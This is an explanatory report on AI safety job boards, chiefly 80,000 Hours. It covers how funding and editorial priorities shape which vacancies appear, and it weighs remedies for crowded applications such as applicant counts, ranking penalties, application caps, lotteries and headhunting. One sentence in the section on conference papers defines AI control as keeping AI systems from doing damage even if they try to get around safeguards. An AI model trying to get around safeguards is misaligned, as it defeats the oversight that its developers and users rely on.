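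Theoretical research has a similar problem. Agent foundations, for example, is the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to prove things about them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts ten papers on it, compared with 34 on testing what models can do. The field is active, though small, but many of its openings are short-term.

Dovetail Research offered a ten-week fellowship in agent foundations in 2026 at £30 an hour, or about £12,000 for someone working full-time. PIBBSS offered a six-week residency in mathematical alignment, which was meant to end with each researcher writing a proposal. Iliad, an organisation that supports this kind of research, would then help them seek funding to start a group or continue elsewhere. Theorists may therefore have to create their own jobs, which is harder than applying for existing ones and suits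 fewer people. Money may be less of an obstacle, since PIBBSS described the available funding as "vast".

One large grant could change this. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is probably the organisation that, according to *Sequent*, Irving was founding with the mathematician Daniel Murfet to pursue several lines of research, including theory. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the grant would fund 64 people for five years, more than any organisation had in the 2025 count of technical safety staff. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for him to start an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

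If these organisations advertise widely, theory could go from nearly absent to prominent on the board within a year, without the editors changing their minds about it. The increase would mostly reflect two grants, so it would be weak evidence that theory had become more promising.

A subject can also lack vacancies because nobody has started an organisation to work on it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI policy team said that perhaps most useful activities had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders hadn't received promising applications. The gaps included technology for checking that countries keep to AI treaties, and policy work in many neglected countries. So a category on the board may be empty even though funders are keen to fund the work.

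Coefficient Giving increasingly fills such gaps by choosing a project and headhunting someone to lead it. By 2026 it had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff for this work. The job of leading such a project never appears on a public board, and neither do many other senior jobs. The new organisation's later vacancies can appear there, but only once the board's editors have heard of it.

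People outside the United States and Britain have even fewer options. Most of the government jobs in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* were in those two countries, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few jobs open to applicants worldwide were technical. Even if job boards searched perfectly in every language, they would find few policy jobs in countries where nobody funds them.

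### Papers from outside the field's own organisations

A 2026 survey shows how much safety research happens outside the organisations that usually appear on these boards. The researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It classified 2,328 as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

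About 600 of the safety papers, roughly a quarter, had a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders that the researchers were tracking. As the field grew, that share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the researchers could check in 2026, or about 16%. Among the papers with a link, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, twelve times as many as credited the next most credited philanthropic funder.

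The true number of links is probably higher, because the software searched only for names on a fixed list and could miss a mention deep in an appendix. The survey also defines safety fairly broadly, and includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness (stopping people from fooling a model with misleading inputs). Some of these researchers may have no interest in preventing AI catastrophes, and an editor might reasonably leave out jobs in their groups.

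Universities had only 229 of the 80,000 Hours board's 3,654 AI postings, or 6%, though some of the unclassified employers may also have been academic. Doctoral students usually enter through university admissions or by writing to a professor, which would make much university research hard to find on any list of vacancies. Readers who judge the field by the board will probably overestimate the share of research done at specialist nonprofits and AI companies.

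The number of conference papers on an agenda is also an unreliable guide to its funding and influence. The survey found 27 papers on agent foundations and only 9 on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they try to get around safeguards. Yet Redwood Research, which pioneered control, recently secured more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Researchers publish a lot of safety work in reports and blog posts, which the survey didn't count. An agenda can also have many conference papers but little funding or influence.

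### The July 2026 decision

The editors' clearest choice has been between causes, not between agendas within AI safety. When 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, Barnes explained that he thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years and was quite likely by 2040. With so little time, he thought its arrival was unlikely to go well without much more work. Jobs in other fields would become relatively more important if AI progress plateaued for a long time, but he considered that very unlikely.

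80,000 Hours accepted the objection that progress is easier in the other fields, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this. It gave no figures, so readers can't tell how much easier progress there would have to be to change the decision.

Barnes also considered the objection that some people are better suited to other causes. He replied that fit depends more on the type of role than on the cause, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This argument is more convincing for an accountant than for a malaria specialist with twenty years' experience, and the board dropped the jobs that such a specialist would want. Barnes himself had said in February that many AI safety roles require a lot of background knowledge.

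The editors partly offset the change by slightly loosening their criteria for junior roles in the same fields. Barnes also wrote that 80,000 Hours could be wrong, and that the other work could do just as much good on some reasonable views.

### What readers' clicks show

Barnes answered the worry about losing readers partly by noting that 88% of users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. This is good evidence that the cut would affect a minority of current users, though still about one in eight. It is much weaker evidence that readers would have preferred AI jobs without any encouragement.

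The 2025 strategy was partly meant to change what people clicked on. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* sets out a plan to explain AI risk to more people and drive "more attention to impactful roles on our job board". The editors also raised the standard for other jobs and began highlighting their favourites. People who wanted jobs in global health had good reason to use the board less, and the 88% excludes anyone who stopped visiting before the change took effect.

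In 2024, AI roles drew only slightly more than their share of the board's clicks, so there was little sign that readers already strongly preferred AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast makes it unlikely that the 88% reflects only readers' existing preferences.

Counting people by what they "mostly" clicked on also exaggerates preferences. If three-quarters of the listings were relevant to transformative AI and people clicked at random, about 84% of those who clicked on three roles would have clicked mostly on relevant ones, as would about 90% of those who clicked on five. 80,000 Hours hasn't published the share of listings that counted as relevant, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the clicking reflects preference.

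Commenters had raised the same question about 80,000 Hours' career advice years earlier. When Koehler (2022) asked in *Request for input* how the organisation had influenced effective altruism, a forum user called lincolnq replied that its lists of approved careers nudged people into those careers and away from all others, even though most of the career guide stressed personal fit. If he was right, readers' clicks partly reflect how much the advice influenced them.

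### Can a board avoid taking sides?

A board with no view about which jobs do the most good would duplicate existing general jobs sites. In the 2022 discussion, Ian David Moss said that identifying top career paths and problems was one of the main things 80,000 Hours offered. He suggested keeping the top tier but not ranking the careers within it. Readers who disagree with 80,000 Hours' priorities can use other boards, although these depend heavily on it for AI safety jobs.

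The editors are open about which causes they prioritise. Barnes has said that "what we post is shaped by our own values", and that they choose roles for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years. He recommends other boards to people who are less sure about that.

80,000 Hours has published much less about its priorities within AI safety than about its priorities among causes. A reader can find out why the board no longer lists a senior malaria job, but not whether the editors think interpretability (studying how models work inside) deserves more people than agent foundations. The highlighted roles reflect conversations with experts whom 80,000 Hours hasn't named, and outsiders can't see the ratings that affect the order of listings. Its openness about causes is therefore only a partial defence against the charge that the board favours some research agendas.

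### Counting jobs by agenda

The public data don't sort the board's listings by research agenda. The tags describe skills, so "research" covers 1,571 postings, or 43% of the AI total, without distinguishing between kinds of safety research. The June 2026 snapshot of vacancies at eight safety organisations allows a crude count by agenda if each job is classified by its employer's main line of work.

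| Employer's main work | Open roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how models work inside (Goodfire) | 24 | 35% |
| Testing models (Apollo Research, AI Security Institute, METR) | 21 | 30% |
| Broad safety work (Center for AI Safety) | 15 | 22% |
| Data and forecasts on AI progress (Epoch AI) | 5 | 7% |
| Courses (BlueDot Impact) | 2 | 3% |
| Welfare of AI systems (Eleos AI) | 2 | 3% |

The count classifies openings by their employer's main line of work, so an accounting job at Goodfire would count as interpretability, and every job at the AI Security Institute counts as testing, though the institute does other work too. None of the eight employers specialises in theory, and the project, like a job board, would miss a small theory group that recruits by email. Still, by this count, about two-thirds of the openings at these employers came from two lines of work, before any board's editors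 had chosen among them.

Reading the 1,571 research postings could give a better answer. Agent foundations accounted for 1.2% of the safety papers in the conference survey, and the same share of the postings would be about 18. A count below 10 would probably not be due to chance, but it wouldn't show that the editors were biased, because few such jobs may have existed. Researchers would also need to see the vacancies the editors rejected to separate the editors' influence from the funders'.

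So far, there is clear evidence only of the preferences 80,000 Hours has announced, such as excluding capabilities jobs at frontier companies and favouring AI over other causes. It is less clear whether its priorities have affected policy listings. 80,000 Hours noticed that demand for policy skills on its board rose after mid-2023, around the time it ranked AI governance and policy as its top career path. The editors may have started looking harder for policy jobs, but there were probably also more to find, since Britain was setting up its AI Safety Institute that year.

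A bias against theoretical research is plausible but unproven. Editors who expect transformative AI within five years have a reason to prefer research that could produce useful results quickly, and they probably know the larger empirical organisations better. But no one has pointed to a good theoretical job that the board rejected for either reason, and a shortage of salaried theoretical posts could also explain why the board lists few of them.

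## What would spread applicants more widely, and what would it cost?

Job boards can change how people find existing vacancies, but they can't list work that nobody has funded. Employers have more control, because they decide when to stop taking applications and what to do with good candidates they turn down. Most experiments on these remedies were run in labour markets much larger than AI safety, so the effects may differ in size here.

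### Showing how many people have applied

Job-seekers usually can't tell how many other people are applying for a job. Gee (2016), in *The More You Know*, analysed an experiment in which LinkedIn told them. For 16 days in 2012, about 580,000 people who opened a vacancy saw how many others had applied or started to, while 1.7 million people didn't. Seeing the number made people about 3.5% more likely to finish an application. Whether the number was high or low made little difference, so showing it increased applications without clearly shifting them towards vacancies with fewer applicants.

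The experiments described earlier, in which applicant counts did move people towards vacancies with fewer applicants, took place on Facebook's job board. Bhole, Fradkin and Horton think timing explains the difference from LinkedIn (*Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*, 2021). Facebook users saw the counts in the list of jobs, where they could compare them, while LinkedIn users saw a count only after choosing a vacancy. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026), the later version of the study, added a survey experiment and concluded that people would rather avoid competition than follow the crowd. Most of the Facebook jobs didn't require a degree, though, and a high applicant count might put fewer people off a research post at Anthropic.

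80,000 Hours could fairly easily show how many clicks each job on its list gets, but not how many applications, because people apply on employers' own sites. A job with few clicks might still have hundreds of applicants from LinkedIn. Employers could provide better figures with almost no effort by stating how many people applied the last time they filled a similar post, and how many of those they interviewed. The number interviewed matters because 400 applicants may include only a dozen serious candidates.

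Large applicant counts could discourage people who would do the job well. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, an 80,000 Hours employee argued that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out of jobs they could do well. Gee's results offer some reassurance, because the counts seemed to raise women's applications more than men's, although the difference was clear on only one of her three measures.

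### Changing the order

The easiest change would be to list equally rated jobs in a new random order for each visitor, so that no employer is always first. A board could go further and move a job down once enough people have shown interest in it.

VolunteerMatch, an American site that listed volunteering opportunities, tried to spread volunteers more widely by changing its search ranking. It used to show everyone in a zip code the same opportunities in the same order, based on distance and how recently each was posted. According to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026), some organisations got more volunteers than they could handle and others got none. Vahideh Manshadi, Daniela Saban and two colleagues wrote a new ranking algorithm, SmartSort, which lowers an opportunity's position after each sign-up. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch’s Search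 Algorithm* reports tests in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California. In both, about 8% more opportunities a week got at least one sign-up, and the total number of sign-ups didn't fall significantly. VolunteerMatch then made SmartSort its default.

80,000 Hours could do something similar by dividing each job's score by, say, 1 + clicks/200. If two jobs were published on the same day, one rated 9 with 600 clicks and the other rated 4 with 50, the first would currently score twice as much as the second. The penalty would reduce the first job's score to a quarter of its current value and the second's to four-fifths, so the second job would appear above the first.

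However, a volunteering opportunity may need only one person, while an employer wants to choose among applicants. A penalty that starts too early could hide an excellent job before the right person has seen it. It would also partly override the editors' ratings, which are why many people use a curated board. Starting the penalty only after a few hundred clicks would limit both problems.

### Recommending different jobs to different people

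Personal recommendations could spread applicants out or concentrate them further. Suppose 3,000 people used 80,000 Hours' portal and each got ten recommendations from 120 new AI roles. If the portal spread these evenly, it would recommend each role to 250 people. If it gave everyone the same ten, it would recommend those roles to all 3,000 people and never recommend the other 110.

*LiJAR* (2017), a talk about LinkedIn's system for redistributing applications, describes how some vacancies get too many applications, partly because the company is popular, while others get too few. The system forecasts how many applications a job will get and raises or lowers that job's recommendation score accordingly.

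*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each person has the same amount of attention to give, and each job must receive an equal share of the total. The cost of matching a person to a job is −ln(*p*), where *p* is a score between 0 and 1 for how well they suit each other, so better matches have lower costs. The table gives made-up scores for two people and two jobs.

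| | Famous company | Small nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An ordinary recommender would rank the company first for both Ana and Ben. Sending Ana to the company and Ben to the nonprofit would give a total penalty of −ln(0.9) − ln(0.3), or about 1.31. Swapping them would reduce the penalty to about 0.45, because Ana gives up very little by switching, while Ben would be a poor match for the nonprofit.

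ReCon doesn't impose this solution. It trains the recommender to keep two quantities low at once:

total loss = prediction error + λ × transport cost

A larger λ puts more weight on spreading applicants out. Mashayekhi and colleagues tested the method on ten days of applications from the Flemish public employment service and ten from the recruitment site CareerBuilder. With some values of λ, the recommendations were spread more evenly across jobs and predicted people's actual applications about as well as before. The tests used old data, so they don't show whether anyone would have followed the new recommendations or got a job.

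A simpler method, tried on real applicants in New York City, is to cap how many people are recommended each option. Pupils there rank high school programmes, and the city tells them which ones they are almost certain to get into. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated recommending every suitable programme to every eligible pupil. In the simulation, so many pupils applied to the same programmes that the "almost certain" predictions became false, especially for pupils with few good schools nearby. The researchers therefore used past data to work out how many pupils they could safely send to each programme, and capped the recommendations at that number.

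In a randomised trial, 16.4% of the 444 pupils who got recommendations applied to a recommended programme. Of the 822 pupils who got none, 10.5% applied to a programme that would have been recommended to them. No pupil who got recommendations missed out on a recommended programme because it rejected them. But only about 73 of these pupils had applied to one, too few to crowd many schools even without a cap. The simulations are therefore the main evidence that the cap works.

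A job board would find it harder to set a cap than New York does. New York knows how many places each school has and can simulate who gets them, whereas an employer may have one post and choose by interview. 80,000 Hours could still recommend each role only to the few hundred users who suit it best and leave it on the public list for everyone else. It would need to tell users about the limit, because they would otherwise assume the portal shows them their best options.

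Better personal advice doesn't remove the need for a cap. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the French public employment service. Recommendations did better when they accounted for both how much someone would like a job and their chance of getting it. For example, a job worth 10 to someone with a 2% chance of getting it has an expected value of 0.2, while one worth 6 with a 10% chance has an expected value of 0.6. (The paper's index also accounts for the effort of applying and the value of continuing to search.) But the model treats each person's chance as fixed. If a portal sent everyone to the second job, their chances would soon fall below 10%.

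### Introducing unfamiliar employers

Some people avoid small organisations because they can't tell whether they are any good. A board could help by listing when each one started, who funds it, how many people work there and what it has produced.

The evidence for this is indirect. ideas42, a behavioural science nonprofit, tested pop-up messages that suggested smaller local charities to online donors. It concluded that donors were interested in these charities but needed to see them at the right moment. Choosing an employer is a much bigger decision than making a donation, so a profile might matter less than the salary, or might matter more because the applicant has more to lose.

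Between 2023 and early 2026, 538 organisations other than Anthropic and the AI Security Institute posted AI jobs. Profiling them all, at an hour each, would take about 15 working weeks, and the profiles would soon need updating. Editors could start with employers that have had to advertise a job twice. Readers might take a profile as an endorsement, so it should include bad news, such as funding that runs out in six months, even though some employers wouldn't like that.

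### Closing after a fixed number of applications

In the forum discussion that Nick started, Aïda Lahlou suggested a limit of about 70 applications to save time for people with no realistic chance. An experiment supports the general idea. In *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman studied about 46,000 jobs on a website for remote freelance work. Half disappeared from public view after 50 applications or five days, but the employer could reopen a job by pressing a button.

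Only about 7% of employers pressed it. The later paper, *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024), reports that the cap cut applications by 11% with no noticeable effect on whether employers hired someone or how well the match worked out. Employers hired more early applicants and fewer late ones, and each application was about 17% more likely to succeed. The cap affected few jobs but helped many applicants because about 10% of the jobs had been attracting 40% of the applications.

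A strict cap on applications would disadvantage people who hear about a job late. On that site, applications most often arrived about half an hour after a job appeared. 80,000 Hours publishes jobs in daily batches, and other boards copy from it later, so a popular AI safety job with a strict cap could close before most board users saw it. People with young children or demanding jobs would lose out to people who can apply at once, and everyone would have a reason to rush.

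A lottery would be fairer. An employer could ask for a five-minute expression of interest by a fixed date, then randomly invite 70 of those who meet the basic requirements to apply in full. It could invite more if none of the 70 were good enough. This would suit a job that many people can do, but not one that needs a rare combination of skills, since the lottery might leave out the only person who has it.

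Neither method spreads applicants by itself. Someone who arrives too late for a job at a famous company may apply to a small nonprofit or wait for the company's next vacancy. The page that says the job has closed would be a good place to list similar jobs at other employers.

### Shorter first stages

Pivotal, a research fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants, shortened its application form in 2026. According to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, the main part should now take most people less than an hour, and the section for each mentor should take 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted candidates do more later.

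A quicker application form saves time only if it doesn't attract too many extra applicants. If the form takes half as long and twice as many people apply, applicants spend the same total time and staff have twice as many applications to read. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) argues that something like this has happened across the American economy, where employers became choosier and kept vacancies open longer as contacting them became easier.

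Some evidence supports making it harder to apply. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines a freelance site that began to charge workers for applications. Workers applied for fewer jobs, chose ones that suited them better and put more effort into each application, and matches improved. But they became more cautious, preferring familiar work and avoiding employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A fee for AI safety applications would probably push people towards employers they already knew and be unfair to anyone short of money.

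Employers could get some of the benefit of a fee without charging one if they began applications with a few specific questions that quickly rule people in or out. A question about whether someone can legally work in Brussels takes a minute to answer and may save them an afternoon on a writing task.

### Passing on people who nearly got in

A fellowship that has assessed 2,000 people has information that other employers would like to have. MATS, for instance, put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, while some other programmes had places they couldn't fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests several ways to use this information. Rejection emails could list similar programmes that are still open, and tell people who met the standard that they did. Other programmes could let applicants who narrowly missed a place go straight to an interview, or employers could share a database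 of these applicants.

*AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends at least two kinds of letter, one for people who just missed out and one for those who need a lot more training. At five minutes each, sorting the 678 people who reached MATS's mentor stage but didn't get an offer would take about 57 hours. A rejected candidate, writing in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, wanted fellowships to also give references to the promising people they turn down. This could help a lot, because employers in the field rely heavily on recommendations.

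Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose each of five employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If they judge separately, the chance that all five reject the candidate is about 0.2%. If they all use the first employer's score, it is 30%. The applicant who wrote *On failing to get EA jobs* didn't want one failure to affect every later application, and would have agreed to share information for at most a year, because a person's skills and experience can change a lot in that time.

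Employers could reduce the danger by sharing only the names of people they recommend, with the candidates' permission and for a limited time. Even then, if most good candidates end up in the database, employers may start to distrust anyone who isn't in it. Letting recommended candidates go straight to interview is safer than sharing scores because the second employer still makes its own judgement.

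### Headhunting

Siobhan Ball, whose forum post questioned whether effective altruism still lacked talent, thought many employers should skip open hiring rounds. For an ordinary communications job, she would find 10 to 15 people in the directory run by High Impact Professionals, interview a few and hire one. A hiring manager replied that such directories are a useful supplement but still require a lot of sorting. He also warned that personal networks partly reflect people's preference for others like themselves, whereas anyone can enter an open round. Ball answered that she had meant professional networks, including people whom trusted colleagues consider very competent.

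80,000 Hours runs the best-documented alternative, a headhunting service. It first offered the service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that career advice was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, when it knew more candidates and saw more jobs worth filling. The team sends employers a list of names, but in 2025 it didn't persuade candidates to apply or help assess them.

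The team ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 that led to 24 known placements, or about one for every 20 searches, though there were probably others it didn't know about yet. 80,000 Hours reported that language models had cut the staff time for each search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. Even if only one search in 20 leads to a placement, at five minutes each that is less than two hours of staff time per placement, not counting employers' time or the time spent building the system.

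In late 2025, however, 80,000 Hours stopped working towards full automation and moved its effort to searches in which people work with AI. According to a summer 2026 recruitment post coordinated by De Santis (2026), an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. The team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

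The team called the gaps in this database its biggest constraint, since about half the people eventually hired were never in it. The team offered £112,000 to £130,000 a year for someone to fill the gaps, partly through partnerships with fellowships. The gaps are also a good argument against replacing open rounds with the database, because an employer that relied only on it would have missed about half of these hires and might not have found anyone as good.

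Whether headhunting spreads candidates depends on which employers use it. The team ran its 187 searches for 79 employers. That is more than the 54 entries on the job board's organisations page, so the team probably serves some employers that the page leaves out. But it is far fewer than the 540 organisations that advertised AI jobs on the board over three years, and an employer has to know about the service to use it. The totals also don't show how evenly the team divided its searches. The employer with the most searches could have had anywhere from three to 109.

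The stated preference for excellent searches for "top orgs" suggests a focus on favoured employers. So far, the clearest benefit is that those employers consider more people, which doesn't mean that more employers get good candidates. Many of the best people already have jobs, so headhunters can fill a post at one organisation but leave one vacant at another. If dozens of employers search the same database for similar skills, they may all contact the same few people.

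80,000 Hours could counter this by reserving some searches for organisations with, say, fewer than 20 staff, which have the least time to look for candidates themselves. It would then run fewer searches for larger organisations that it thinks are doing more important work.

### What a job-seeker can do now

Job seekers don't have to wait for these changes. 80,000 Hours offers its full list as a spreadsheet, so they can sort it by employer and hide the ten best-known names to see what remains. Unfamiliar employers need more checking, and applicants can reasonably ask how long the funding will last, who would supervise the work and how many people applied last time. The reason to look further is to find a better fit, since less famous employers aren't always easier to get into. The Cape Town fellowship, for example, has a tiny acceptance rate.

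Reading several AI safety job boards helps only if they list different jobs, so a second board that copies 80,000 Hours adds little. Probably Good's full board and AI Safety Careers may list other roles, though applicants need to read AI Safety Careers carefully because it includes jobs that aren't really about safety. Employers' own vacancy pages are better still. A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* listed more than 60 other places to look, including USAJobs for American government jobs and EuroBrussels for European policy jobs. 80,000 Hours' editors may not fully cover either kind of work.

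Applying early may help applicants. Bhole and colleagues found that employers on Facebook's job board were more likely to read and answer early applications, although better candidates may have applied sooner. Applying early probably matters less for fellowships whose reviewers read every application after a deadline.

*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* provides a simple calculator for deciding whether to apply to very selective programmes. If the first stage takes two hours and the applicant values their time at £50 an hour, applying costs them £100. With a 3.5% chance of success, and ignoring later stages, applying is worthwhile if a place would be worth more than about £2,900 to them (£100 divided by 0.035). The post suggests a lower hourly value for people who enjoy applying and a much higher one for those who hate it. The 3.5% is an average over everyone who applied,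 so applicants should also adjust it to reflect their own chances.

Finally, people can join the databases that headhunters search and, if they are comfortable with it, tick the box that lets an employer share their application with other organisations. This takes a few minutes, and an organisation they would never have thought of might contact them.
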